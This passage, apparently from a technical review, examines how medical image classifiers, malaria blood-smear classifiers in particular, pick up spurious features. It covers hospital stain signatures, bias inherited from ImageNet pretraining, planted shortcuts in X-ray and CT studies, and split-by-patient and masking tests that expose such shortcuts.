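Suppose four clinics with 50 smears each have 40, 30, 20 and 10 infected ones, and the researchers want two folds. If they pair the clinic that has 40 with the one that has 10, and the other two with each other, each fold has 50 infected and 50 uninfected smears, and the sum of squared differences from the targets is zero. Pairing 40 with 30 would give the folds 70 and 30 infected smears. Each of the four counts would be 20 away from its target of 50, and the sum would be 1,600.

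The average AUC drop of 0.069 mentioned earlier covers individual results ranging from a gain of 0.042 to a loss of 0.291. Ordinary cross-validation had suggested that 56 of the 58 characteristics were predictable. When each hospital's data was kept in a single fold, the AUC fell for 51 of those 56, and for 20 of the 56 the network no longer did significantly better than chance.

| Characteristic | AUC, ordinary folds | AUC, each hospital in one fold |
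|---|---|---|
| Mucinous type, colorectal cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |
| *RHOA* mutation, head and neck cancer | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| *ALK* fusion, lung adenocarcinoma | 0.637 | 0.417 |
| Progression within three years, squamous lung cancer | 0.589 | 0.485 |

Performance usually fell less for characteristics that pathologists can see in the tissue. Mucinous tumours, which produce a lot of mucus, remained detectable, and results for hormone receptors in breast cancer hardly changed. *TP53* gene mutations also remained predictable in several cancers. Performance fell most where the link between the tissue and the label was already weak or uncertain, which is also where a researcher would be most tempted to report a surprising discovery.

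Part of the drop may come from domain shift, because the networks also had to classify slides with unfamiliar stains. Some of the mutations are rare, so chance could have affected their results. Separating hospitals can also hide a real biological link if it occurs at only one of them, as Howard and colleagues acknowledge. The loss of 20 characteristics therefore doesn't prove that the networks used a shortcut for each one.

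Slides from the University of Chicago, the only hospital in the breast cancer data where most patients had African ancestry, provide more direct evidence that the networks used site signatures. The network wrongly predicted African ancestry for tissue from Chicago's patients of European ancestry more often with ordinary cross-validation than with site-preserving cross-validation. This would be expected if the network had learned to associate Chicago's stain with African ancestry, although only three of the 20 patients had European ancestry.

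Stain normalisation helped somewhat. The share of predictable characteristics that became undetectable fell from 36% to between 18% and 27%, depending on the method. Howard and colleagues recommend it, but not as a substitute for separating the hospitals.

### Plates, batches and cell density

Spurious features can arise even when a laboratory carefully controls how it grows and photographs cells. In *It's easy to fool yourself*, Venugopalan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2019) describe two attempts to detect disease in cultured human cells. The researchers grew the cells in 96-well plates and repeated each experiment in batches weeks apart.

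Inception-v4, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, extracted features from the images without further training. In a plot of these features, the images clustered strongly by batch. A simple linear classifier could also predict a cell's batch, plate, row and column from the features better than chance. The test used control wells and compared the results with those from shuffled features, so the classifier was unlikely to be only fitting noise.

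In an early version of the experiment, cells near the centre of each plate were in better focus than those near the edge. If a laboratory put the healthy cells in the middle and the diseased cells around them, a network could classify them by sharpness. The researchers had spread the cell lines across the plates to reduce such effects, and they later combined images taken at several focal depths.

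In the first case study, researchers trained a network to detect spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease of the nerves that control movement, from images of skin cells. The dataset had about two million images, but they came from only 12 patients and 15 healthy people. For each test, the researchers held out one patient and one healthy person. The network did better than chance in 11 of the 12 tests and failed only in the one test where both people's cells had come from the same laboratory. It may therefore have learned to recognise the source laboratory, though it could also have failed because those two people were unusual.

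The second study compared motor neurons with and without a mutation linked to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). A model that used only the number of cells in each image did about as well as the full network. Heat maps of the regions that most affected the network's predictions also highlighted empty areas in images it correctly classified as showing cells without the mutation. Venugopalan and colleagues treat cell density as a confounder, but density would be a real effect of the mutation if the mutation affected how many neurons survived.

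Researchers can extend site-preserving tests to batches. *MorphoHELM* (2026), a benchmark for microscopy features, measures how well the features match images of cells given the same treatment. One test excludes images from the same batch, and another excludes images from the same institution. A clinic could similarly test its malaria classifier on smears from staining days left out of training, provided that each day included both infected and uninfected smears.

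### Whether pretraining makes the signals easier to use

ImageNet features are likely to expose site signatures even when labels are scarce. The pretrained network already responds to colours and textures, so a new head only needs to give those features more weight. ResNet-18 also averages each of its final maps over 49 positions, which may make site signatures easier to detect. If a parasite raises the response by 1 at a single position, the average rises by about 0.02. A stain that raises the response by 0.1 everywhere raises the average by 0.1, five times as much.

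A large difference also takes fewer examples to learn. If a feature's average differs between two groups by four standard deviations, one image from each group will usually reveal the difference. If the averages differ by half a standard deviation, it takes about 32 images from each group before the difference is twice its standard error. A network fine-tuned on 100 smears could therefore learn a strong stain difference long before a subtle sign of infection.

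Experiments confirm that pretrained features contain information about which hospital an image came from. Dehkharghanian, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues (2023), in *Biased data, biased AI*, took features from an ImageNet-pretrained DenseNet-121 that had never been trained on tissue images. A small network trained on those features identified, with 70% accuracy, which of 24 hospitals had supplied a slide. Hospitals supplied different mixes of cancers, so recognising the organ could have helped identify the hospital, but accuracy was still 65% within a single type of lung cancer.

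Training the network for diagnosis made it easier to identify the hospital from its features. With features from a version trained to classify cancer types, the hospital could be identified with 86% accuracy across the 24 hospitals. For the lung cancer slides, this accuracy rose from 65% to 76% after the researchers retrained only the last block of layers, and to 78% after they retrained all the layers. Dehkharghanian and colleagues conclude that the network used hospital signatures to classify cancer. That is plausible, but training on tissue could also have improved the network's features for stain and texture even if it didn't use them for diagnosis.

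The claim about very few labels is still an inference. The hospital classifier was trained on thousands of labelled slides, and neither this study nor the work on cell plates measured how accuracy changed as labels became scarce or included an untrained network for comparison. That comparison matters because Svatko, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for BioImaging*, found that untrained networks matched leading pretrained ones in many microscopy benchmark tests, so some simple signals may be easy to use without pretraining.

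Even if pretraining makes site signatures easier to learn, it may not make a classifier rely on them more, because it can also make signs of disease easier to learn. Researchers could test this by training ImageNet-pretrained and randomly initialised networks on the same 10, 50 or 100 labelled smears from two clinics, with infection more common at one. Testing the networks on smears where infection is more common at the other clinic would show which relied more on site signatures.

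## Spurious features brought over from the photographs

Even if a clinic collects its smears carefully, the network's pretraining on a million photographs could cause problems in two ways. First, the network may inherit a bias from pretraining. For example, it may have learned to react to yellow discs and may still do so after fine-tuning on smears that contain none. Second, the pretrained features may make it easier to learn a shortcut present in the clinic's own images, such as a link between stain and infection. Better-balanced local data would remove that shortcut but might not remove the inherited bias.

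The controlled experiments on both effects used everyday photographs, X-rays, and CT and MRI scans. None tested either effect on blood smears or tissue slides, so applying the results to microscopy is an inference.

### Why a sensitivity can survive fine-tuning

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain inherited bias with a linear classifier. As in the earlier linear examples, fine-tuning only adds multiples of the local images to the weights, so a weight keeps its pretrained value if the input it multiplies is zero in every local image.

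Suppose x₁ measures how much an image looks like a parasite and x₂ measures the brightness of a yellow patch. Pretraining gave x₂ a weight of 3. None of the clinic's smears has a yellow patch, so fine-tuning changes the weight on x₁ but not the weight on x₂. Later, an uninfected smear gets a total score of −2, or a 12% probability of infection. If someone marks the slide with a yellow pen, so that x₂ = 1, the score rises to 1 and the probability to 73%.

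The same applies to patterns spread over many pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, but fine-tuning on 500 smears can change the weights along at most 500 independent directions and leaves the rest unchanged. Feature distortion has the same cause, except that in that case the unchanged directions held useful features.

A clinic discards the ImageNet head, and with it any weights that linked yellow discs to tennis balls, but it keeps the features that respond to yellow discs. The new head may give those features large weights because they also help to classify smears, and a yellow disc would then shift the diagnosis. Many training recipes also include weight decay, which gradually shrinks all the weights and could weaken responses that the new head doesn't use.

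### A yellow square planted in ImageNet

Salman and colleagues tested whether this happens in real networks by adding a small yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog photographs without changing their labels. They pretrained one ResNet-18 on the altered photographs and another on the originals, then fine-tuned both on other sets of photographs, including birds, flowers, food and aircraft. None of the fine-tuning images contained the square. The researchers then added it to test images and counted how many correct answers became wrong.

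| Local training images | Head-only fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No yellow squares | Bias survives | Bias survives, but is weaker |
| Yellow squares spread evenly across categories | Some bias survives | Bias disappears |

Altering a small share of the dog photographs was enough to produce the effect. Altering more made the original ImageNet network more sensitive to the square but did not strengthen the effect after fine-tuning. The frequency of a spurious pattern in ImageNet may therefore not predict well how much it will affect a clinic's classifier.

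The bottom row of the table is consistent with the linear argument. Once the local images include yellow squares in every category, the gradient acts on the network's response to the squares. Full fine-tuning, unlike head-only fine-tuning, can then remove this response from the features.

Using ResNet-18 probably made full fine-tuning look riskier than it usually is. Salman and colleagues repeated the basic experiment with other network designs, and the bias survived head-only fine-tuning in all of them. After full fine-tuning, however, every other design seemed more resistant to the yellow square than ResNet-18. They ran this comparison on only one local dataset, CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten categories.

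They also tested a more natural bias by pretraining a network to tell cats from dogs on photographs in which people appeared with the dogs but never with the cats. They then fine-tuned it on 970 photographs of cats and dogs without people, about as many images as a small clinic might have. The network remained highly sensitive to people after both head-only and full fine-tuning. Pretraining and fine-tuning had the same task here, so the old link between people and dogs was directly relevant to the new labels. ImageNet has no category for malaria, so such a direct link is less likely in a blood-smear classifier.

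### Tennis balls, fences and corner text

These experiments relied on biases that the researchers had created or strengthened, but ordinary ImageNet networks also have biases. Salman and colleagues found that pasting a round yellow shape onto photographs made a network more likely to label them "tennis ball", and pasting a chain-like pattern made "chainlink fence" more likely.

They fine-tuned such networks on CIFAR-10, which has no category for either object, and pasted the same patterns onto its test photographs. The predictions shifted heavily towards particular categories after both head-only and full fine-tuning. Networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 still spread their predictions for the altered photographs almost evenly over the ten categories, as they should, because the test set has equal numbers of each. A cowboy hat had a similar effect to the patterns, and the fence pattern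 also shifted the predictions of networks fine-tuned on birds, flowers, food and scenes.

This is the clearest evidence that ordinary ImageNet pretraining can leave a bias that training from scratch would not produce. It doesn't show how common such biases are, because the researchers chose patterns they expected to affect an ImageNet network. In microscopy images, an air bubble might resemble the yellow disc, and the ruled grid of a counting chamber might resemble the fence, but these are only guesses about where to look for similar biases.

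A sensitivity can also persist without visibly affecting diagnosis. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) examined an ImageNet-pretrained vision transformer. Its attention heads, which are separate from the last layer that this text calls the head, determine how much information the network takes from each patch of an image. One attention head focused on the top-left corner in 123 of 200 chest X-rays, often where a hospital had printed text. When they replaced that corner with realistic tissue texture, the focus on the lungs increased by about half in the affected images.

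They then fine-tuned every layer on 200 X-rays. The attention head still favoured the corner in 121 of the 123 images. But disabling the matching head in a separate classifier already fine-tuned for X-rays changed only 5% of diagnoses, and images with the corner focus were no more affected than the others. Disabling two more heads changed 10%, again with no extra effect on those images.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information. They may be right, but the classifier may also not use the text for diagnosis. They did not examine a network trained from scratch, so the experiment can't show whether the sensitivity to text came from ImageNet. The experiment is evidence that this sensitivity survives fine-tuning, but not that it causes wrong diagnoses.

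### When local images overwrite the bias

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They used photographs of celebrities' faces and fine-tuned every layer of ResNet-50. One network had first learned to classify the faces as men or women, which made it extremely sensitive to gender. Three control networks had first learned to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces.

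The researchers fine-tuned all four networks to recognise 11 other attributes, using 1,024 photographs for each. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in the false positive rate, the share of people without an attribute whom the network wrongly labels as having it. The gender-trained network was more biased than every control for four attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eye bags), but not for the other seven.

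This was a fairly lenient test, because the control networks could also have learned to use gender. In the detailed results for earrings and eye bags, both kinds of pretrained network were more biased than a network trained from scratch until the training set became very large. But with few photographs, the network trained from scratch was much less accurate.

More local photographs reduced the difference in bias between the gender-trained and control networks. Their biases converged at about 512 photographs for earrings and about 4,096 for eye bags. Both figures are rough, especially the one for earrings, because the gender-trained network was still slightly more biased at 1,024 photographs in the earlier comparison.

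Changing the mix of photographs also helped. Wang and Russakovsky took a network pretrained with MoCo, a method that doesn't use labels, and fine-tuned it to recognise eye bags. In the original mix, only 20% of the people with eye bags were women, and the network produced many more false positives for men than for women. The researchers then raised that share, either by choosing different photographs or by giving some existing ones more weight in training. The test photographs kept the original mix.

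| Women among people with eye bags | AUC, different photographs | Gap in false positives (points) | AUC, reweighted photographs | Gap in false positives (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 46 | 0.892 | 45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 | 0.886 | 34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 | 0.86 | 17 |

Choosing different photographs worked better than reweighting, but reweighting needs no new labels. A malaria clinic could similarly give more weight to uninfected smears with the stain that usually accompanies infection. With 128 photographs instead of 1,024, Wang and Russakovsky had to change the mix more to reduce the bias.

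They found that sample size had a similar effect when pretraining had left out one form of what a network was later meant to recognise. For example, a network might learn about blond hair but not brown hair in pretraining, then learn to recognise light hair of either colour. With 128 local photographs, the AUC on the omitted form was on average 0.124 lower than that of a network pretrained on that form, and with 1,024 it was 0.036 lower.

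### Why the results differ

Wang and Russakovsky attribute their disagreement with Salman and colleagues mainly to frozen layers. This fits the experiment with yellow squares in every local category, where full fine-tuning removed a bias that head-only fine-tuning could not. But frozen layers can't explain why the fence pattern influenced fully fine-tuned networks, or why the presence of people influenced the classifier of cats and dogs.

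The outcome probably also depends on whether the spurious feature appears in the local images. Every face in Wang and Russakovsky's photographs showed someone labelled as a man or a woman, so each training step could adjust the response to gender. The local photographs of cats and dogs contained no people, and CIFAR-10 had no fence category. This could explain why 4,096 faces overwrote a gender bias, while 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs did not remove the response to a fence.

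More images help only if they weaken the link between the feature and the label. In a further test, Wang and Russakovsky selected photographs of everyday scenes in which the objects strongly predicted whether the person was a man or a woman. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 photographs widened the gap in bias between the gender-trained network and a control. They suggest that the link was more useful to keep because it was so strong in the local data. A clinic whose infected smears all have the same unusual stain could have the same problem, however many smears it labels.

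Across the 11 facial attributes, pretrained bias also mattered more when gender, the spurious feature, was easier to learn than the attribute, and when the two were more closely linked in the local photographs. Earrings were easier to learn than eye bags and less closely linked to gender, which may be why they needed fewer photographs. A malaria parasite is probably more like eye bags, because it is harder to learn than the stain. The figure of 4,096 photographs isn't a target for blood smears, but it is a reason not to assume that 500 will be enough.

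One of Salman and colleagues' results is hard to reconcile with the others. They pretrained a network to sort faces into old and young, using photographs in which most of the old faces were men and most of the young ones women. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 photographs with equal numbers of old men, young men, old women and young women. Even after full fine-tuning, the network remained more sensitive to gender than one pretrained on balanced data. Their settings imply only about 200 training steps, which may have been too few to remove the bias.

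The best-supported way for a clinic to remove an inherited bias is to fine-tune the whole network on images in which the suspected feature appears with every diagnosis. For example, the clinic can include different stains and pen marks among both its infected and uninfected smears. It can only do this for features it already suspects.

### Shortcuts planted in X-rays and CT scans

Starting from ImageNet could also make it easier for a network to learn shortcuts from the local images. In *Source Matters*, Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this by comparing ImageNet pretraining with pretraining on RadImageNet, a collection of about a million CT, MRI and ultrasound images. They fine-tuned the networks on small sets of local images, including 248 chest X-rays and 500 CT images for detecting lung masses.

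They added an artificial sign to a share of the diseased training images, which varied from 0% to 100%. The sign was a small text tag, a slight smoothing that imitated noise reduction, or extra noise too faint to see. In the test set, they put the same sign on every healthy image instead. A network that had learned to use the sign would therefore rank the healthy images above the diseased ones, giving an AUC below 0.5.

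When all the diseased CT images in the training set had the tag, the ImageNet network's AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.02, and the RadImageNet network's fell to 0.22. Smoothing lowered the ImageNet network's AUC from 0.70 to 0.01 and the RadImageNet network's from 0.83 to 0.60. On test images with the same mixture as the training images, the two networks performed similarly, so an ordinary test would not have shown the difference.

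At the 100% setting, the tag perfectly predicted disease in the training data, so training did not penalize the networks for relying on it. The drop to 0.02 is therefore less surprising than the RadImageNet network's AUC of 0.60 after smoothing. That network must still have used real signs of disease, even though an easier rule was available.

Juodelyte and colleagues also tested a bias that involved no artificial mark, choosing X-rays so that women were more likely to have a partly collapsed lung. When the test set reversed this link, the ImageNet network again did worse than the RadImageNet one, but by a smaller average margin of 0.12 AUC. With extra noise in X-rays, both networks relied about equally heavily on the shortcut. RadImageNet contains no X-rays, so pretraining on medical images may protect a network only if they resemble the local ones.

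The comparison with randomly initialised networks is the most important for deciding whether ImageNet caused the problem. On the X-rays, these networks learned so little that they classified every image as healthy, the more common label, which made them seem immune to the planted signs. On the CT images, which were evenly divided between healthy and diseased, their performance fell about as much as the ImageNet networks' did.

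These results are good evidence that RadImageNet pretraining made networks less likely to rely on some shortcuts, but much weaker evidence that ImageNet pretraining made them more likely to rely on any, since networks without pretraining had a similar problem. A clinic that trained from scratch would therefore lose the accuracy gained from ImageNet without necessarily making its classifier safer.

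In a broader study, *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) similarly conclude that, as a rule of thumb, pretraining can help a network cope with unfamiliar kinds of image but doesn't correct biases in the fine-tuning data. They found that a very small, uniform dataset without such biases could produce a more robust network than a large, varied dataset with them.

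### Fine detail as a shortcut

Juodelyte and colleagues suggest that RadImageNet might make a network less likely to use a planted sign, such as a text tag, because an ImageNet network already has features for detecting text, as letters help it recognise objects like computer keyboards. They did not test this idea. A follow-up by some of the same researchers instead examined whether a network uses fine or coarse patterns.

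Any image can be separated into spatial frequencies. Low frequencies describe slow changes in brightness, such as shading across a slide, while high frequencies describe fine edges and grain. In *Exploring connections of spectral analysis and transfer learning in medical imaging*, Lu, Juodelyte and colleagues (2024) calculated how much a small change in each pixel would alter a network's error. They used a Fourier transform to separate this map of sensitivities into frequencies, and added up the strength at each frequency over all directions.

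An ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 was more sensitive to middle and high frequencies, and a RadImageNet-pretrained one to low frequencies. Fine-tuning on lung CT or knee MRI images shifted both towards finer detail but largely preserved this difference. The researchers planted shortcuts by adding noise to the CT images and smoothing the MRI images. Both changes affected mainly the middle and high frequencies, and the ImageNet network relied on these shortcuts more than the RadImageNet network did.

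To test whether this was a coincidence, Lu and colleagues altered the pretraining images, removing fine detail from ImageNet and making all frequencies equally strong in RadImageNet. This reversed the ranking. The network pretrained on blurred photographs resisted the shortcuts about as well as the original RadImageNet network, or better, while the one pretrained on altered radiology images learned the shortcut.

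This is the strongest evidence that the content of the pretraining images affects which local shortcuts a network learns. However, blurring the ImageNet photographs made many categories too hard to tell apart, so the researchers merged all 1,000 into three: living things, artefacts and everything else. The simpler task may have contributed to the change. The blurred photographs also gave the network little practice with fine detail, which could be a serious loss for a classifier that has to find parasites.

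If the explanation also holds for microscopy, ImageNet pretraining should make a network especially sensitive to differences in focus, sharpening, camera noise and file compression. It would matter less for an overall difference in stain colour, which is a low-frequency signal. All of these differences are among the site signatures described earlier, so a clinic that corrected only the colour would miss the fine-grained ones.

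Networks trained on tissue can learn low-frequency shortcuts without any pretraining, so avoiding ImageNet does not rule them out. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, trained ResNet-50 from scratch on colorectal tissue and several other kinds of image in which texture matters more than outline, such as fabrics. The networks relied mostly on a few of the lowest frequencies. When the researchers removed these from both the training and test images, accuracy rose by up to 10%, depending on the dataset. The networks had therefore neglected more useful fine detail in favour of simpler features, which the researchers describe as background features such as shading and camera effects.

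### Texture, local shape and colour

Researchers have often described ImageNet networks as biased towards texture. The idea comes from an experiment in which Geirhos and colleagues made pictures with the outline of one object and the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People usually named the outline, while convolutional networks usually named the surface. If networks carried this preference into microscopy, it could help them recognise tissue but also make them more sensitive to the texture left by a scanner.

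Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the experiment was unfair to the networks. The added texture often filled the background as well as the object, and it included some colour and pieces of outline. Participants chose their answers from silhouette icons, which may have led them to look for outlines.

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when they cut each photograph into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces, but only 28% with a six-by-six grid, which breaks up small parts such as an ear or a wheel. People kept 76% with the finer grid. The network therefore depended much more on the shapes of small parts than on texture. With a newer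 training recipe, it kept 62% on the finer grid, so the weakness did not come from the network's design alone.

When tested with the same method, networks for medical images relied most on colour. The features a network relies on therefore vary with the kind of image, so a preference measured on photographs is a poor guide to what a malaria classifier will use. The claim that ImageNet networks prefer texture is too simple to explain failures at a new clinic.

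### The missing microscopy experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a microscopy classifier inherits bias from ImageNet by comparing ImageNet and random starting weights. *From Cats to CTs* (Juodelyte, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes the radiology experiments, also compares the internal features of networks fine-tuned on lymph node tissue, but its tests with planted shortcuts cover only X-rays, CT and MRI.

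The nearest attempt to test whether spurious features carry over from ImageNet is by Okonoda, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They cut tiny squares from the corners and centre of images in thirteen cancer datasets, several of them from microscopy, and trained networks to diagnose cancer from the squares alone. They compared pretrained and random starting weights on only one dataset, a set of close-up skin photographs. Pretraining substantially raised accuracy on the squares only with VGG16, and it lowered accuracy with Inception V3. Okonoda and colleagues conclude that the bias came from the skin dataset and not from ImageNet.

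Their accuracy scores are hard to interpret, though. In the main experiments on this dataset, VGG16 scored about 80.21% on squares from all five positions. Most of the skin lesions were benign, so it probably gave almost every image the same answer. The test also can't detect a response to something that never appears in the squares, such as Salman and colleagues' fence pattern.

A direct test of inherited bias could use 500 blood smears from one clinic, split by patient. Researchers would first look for patterns that change the predictions of an ImageNet network before fine-tuning and that could appear on a slide, such as a bubble, a ruled grid or a coloured pen mark. After checking that the training smears contained none of these patterns, they would fine-tune some networks from ImageNet weights and train others from random weights. They would then add each pattern to the test smears without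 covering any parasites. If there is an inherited bias, the patterns should change a larger share of correct predictions in the ImageNet networks than in the others.

The networks would need similar accuracy on unaltered smears, because one that calls everything uninfected will never change its answer. A network trained from random weights may need a much larger training set to reach that accuracy, as it did in the polyp experiments. Researchers should also fine-tune an ImageNet network on that larger set, to check whether the extra smears alone reduce the bias. Training another network from random weights with the same scale as the ImageNet weights would show whether any remaining difference came from the learned features.

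The two-clinic experiment proposed earlier would test whether pretraining on ImageNet makes local shortcuts easier to learn. Researchers could adapt it to one clinic by slightly changing the colour of some infected training smears in one run and their file compression in another. In the test set, they would make the same change only to uninfected smears. If Lu and colleagues are right, starting from ImageNet would increase reliance on compression more than on colour. Repeating the experiment with 100, 500 and 2,000 smears, using both head-only and full fine-tuning, would show whether a clinic could solve the problem by labelling more of its own slides.

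## Tests that show what a microscopy classifier relies on

Experiments with planted confounders need many training runs and show how a type of network tends to behave, not what one clinic's classifier has learned. A small laboratory can test its own classifier with fewer training runs. It can separate training and test images more strictly, remove the signs of disease from the images, compare the network with methods too simple to diagnose anything, or alter the images and count the diagnoses that change. These tests can expose a spurious feature, but a classifier that passes them all may still rely on one.

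### Keeping each slide's cells together

A random split of the NIH malaria cells puts cells from nearly all 200 patients in both the training and test sets. In *MalariaNet*, Hou, He and colleagues (2026) measured how much this inflates scores by training eight networks with a per-cell split, then again with a slide-disjoint split, which kept all cells with the same case number in one set.

The paper's own network, MalariaNet, has only 21,000 weights, so it can run on a microcontroller. Its accuracy fell from 97.06% with the per-cell split to 95.61% with the slide-disjoint split, and its AUC fell from about 0.994 to 0.988. This means the error rate rose by half, and the chance of ranking an uninfected cell above an infected one doubled from about 0.6% to 1.2%.

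The 1.45-point drop in accuracy is not much larger than the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of 1.02 points. Hou and colleagues rely more on the fact that all eight networks did worse, by 0.25 to 1.45 points. They acknowledge that these results are not independent, because the networks shared the same slides. Some of the drop may also come from less varied training data, since the slide-disjoint split left the networks with cells from about 140 slides instead of nearly all 200.

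The larger ImageNet-pretrained networks lost only 0.25 to 0.47 points. When the researchers retrained three of them from random weights, the loss grew from 0.25 to 0.75 points for ResNet-18 and from 0.39 to 0.97 for MobileNetV2, but barely changed for EfficientNet-B0. Pretraining may therefore make some networks less dependent on recognising slides.

The per-cell split also exaggerated the benefit of a change Hou and colleagues made to MalariaNet. Replacing its last layer with a different kind of classifier seemed to raise accuracy on another laboratory's *vivax* cells by 7.0 points. After slide-disjoint training, the gain was 1.8 points, smaller than its variation of about 5.5 points between runs. The per-cell runs had given similar gains, but they had all trained on cells from the same slides, so their agreement was weak evidence that the gain was real.

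Rajaraman, Antani and colleagues (2018), in *Pre-trained convolutional neural networks as feature extractors toward improved malaria parasite detection*, kept each patient's NIH cells in one fold. Hou and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they write that essentially all earlier work on these cells used per-cell splits. The 2018 paper reports 95.7% accuracy and an AUC of 0.990 from new final layers trained on features from an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, so most of the accuracy on these cells remains when the data are split by patient. One possible reason is that an infected person's smear also contains many uninfected cells, so recognising the slide isn't enough to tell whether a particular cell is infected.

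Leakage can be much worse when all of a patient's images have the same diagnosis. In *AI slipping on tiles* (2019), researchers gave images from the BreaKHis breast cancer set random labels and trained a classifier on features from an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-152. Its Matthews correlation coefficient (0 for guessing, 1 for perfect answers) was 0.354 when they split the data by image and −0.065 when they split it by patient. Nothing in the tissue could predict a random label, so the classifier must have recognised patients from the training set.

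*Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) reports that sharing patients between training and validation data inflated results by up to 41 percentage points. It also describes a prominent lung cancer model whose performance collapsed when other researchers split the data by patient. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) suggests that leakage may partly explain why later studies reported near-perfect scores on a dataset of leukaemia blood images, when the original competition entries had done only moderately well.

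A large drop in the score after splitting by patient is strong evidence that the earlier score was inflated, but it doesn't show what the network recognised. A stable score is less informative, because a batch of dye used mostly for infected slides would also predict infection in new patients. Site-preserving cross-validation can expose such a link between dye and infection when the link differs between hospitals, but a clinic with only its own images can't use this method.

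The uncertainty of the score also depends on the number of slides. Hou and colleagues calculated a 95% interval of ±0.6 points when they treated each test cell as independent. When they resampled whole slides instead, the interval widened to ±1.2 points for two of their test sets and ±3.3 for the third. A clinic should likewise resample patients, not images, when it estimates the uncertainty in its classifier's accuracy.

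### Removing the signs of disease

If a network can still predict the diagnosis from images with every sign of the disease removed, the images must contain something else that predicts it. Okonoda and colleagues used this reasoning when they trained four ImageNet-pretrained networks on the 20-by-20-pixel squares described earlier, which came from the corners and centre of each image. The best-known result is an accuracy of about 93%, which they present as evidence that the networks can detect cancer without medical information.

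That figure comes from photographs of skin, not microscopy. All four networks scored 93.42% on the squares from all four corners. They would get this score if 93.42% of the test images had the same label and they gave that label to every image. Six of the thirteen datasets contain microscope images: BreaKHis at four magnifications, the colorectal set PathMNIST, and a set of breast tissue patches.

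At BreaKHis's lowest magnification, about 69% of the images are malignant. The ranges below cover the five positions from which the squares came.

| Method | Accuracy, whole images (%) | Accuracy, squares (%) | Sensitivity, squares (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "cancer" | About 69 | About 69 | 100 |
| VGG16 | 95.2 | 71.7–72.7 | 99.7–99.8 |
| Inception V3 | 97.1 | 68.0–69.1 | 90.1–92.2 |
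| ResNet-50 | 96.1 | 55.2–58.0 | 52.5–58.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 97.7 | 54.7–56.4 | 50.0–52.6 |

Okonoda and colleagues compare these accuracies with 50%, but a program that ignores the image would beat or roughly match three of the four networks. The fourth, VGG16, did slightly better, but judging by its scores, it labelled about nine in ten benign squares as cancer.

Repeating the experiment with equal classes should have solved this problem, but the PathMNIST test set can't have been balanced. The published scores show that Inception V3 predicted the same class for every square from three of the corners and was still right 81.4% of the time. The other three networks scored between 81.6% and 82.9% on the squares, barely better than predicting that one class every time.

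Okonoda and colleagues report accuracies of up to 88% on squares from BreaKHis, far higher than a network would get at any magnification by labelling every image malignant. On squares from the breast tissue patches, all four networks reached about 85% or more. The squares therefore probably contain information that predicts the label, but that information may be a real sign of disease rather than a spurious feature.

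The corner of a tissue image usually shows more tissue, whereas the corner of a skin photograph may show only healthy skin. The colorectal images have a resolution of 0.5 micrometres per pixel, according to *CRC-HGD* (2026), so a 20-pixel square is 10 micrometres wide, large enough to contain a cell nucleus. The "no cancer" images also include fat and empty background, which a network can recognise from a small pale square without any bias.

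Leakage is another possible explanation. Okonoda and colleagues split the data 80/10/10 and don't mention keeping each patient's images in a single subset. The breast tissue patches come from 162 slides, with about 1,700 patches per slide. Even a tiny square shows the slide's stain, so a network could use the stain to identify a slide from training and predict that slide's most common label.

Blood smears allow a cleaner version of this test because they have gaps between the cells. A clinic could cut squares from these gaps, split them by patient, and train a network to predict infection. If the network clearly outperformed a constant answer on new patients, the background would contain information about the label, but this would not prove that the clinic's main classifier used it. Similarly, networks in *Shortcut Learning in Glomerular AI* (2026) identified almost perfectly which of four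 stains had been used on kidney tissue. This shows that a stain shortcut was available, but not that a diagnostic network would use it.

To test whether its trained classifier uses a feature, the clinic has to give that classifier altered images. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) did this in *Mask of truth* with chest X-rays and an ImageNet-pretrained DenseNet-121. After training on whole X-rays, the network did better on images with the lungs removed than on images showing only the lungs, for all five conditions tested. This is strong evidence that it used information outside the lungs. Some of that information was medically relevant, since an enlarged heart and some fluid around the lungs remain visible when the lungs are masked. The researchers therefore also asked a radiology resident to read masked images.

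The shape of the mask can also reveal the correct label. If a clinic masks only parasites, the network may detect the mask itself. The clinic should also mask parts of uninfected cells, using patches of the same size and shape.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, combine two such tests into a single score. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and calculated

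Φ = A(object only) − A(shortcut only),

where A is the trained network's accuracy on images that contain only the clothing or only the planted shortcut. A positive score means the clothing is the better guide to the label for that network. For a malaria classifier, the clinic could compare accuracy on cells against a plain background with accuracy on the background alone. If these were 85% and 55%, with equal numbers of infected and uninfected smears, Φ would be 30 points. The score can't capture an overall change in stain, because the stain colours the cells as well as the background.

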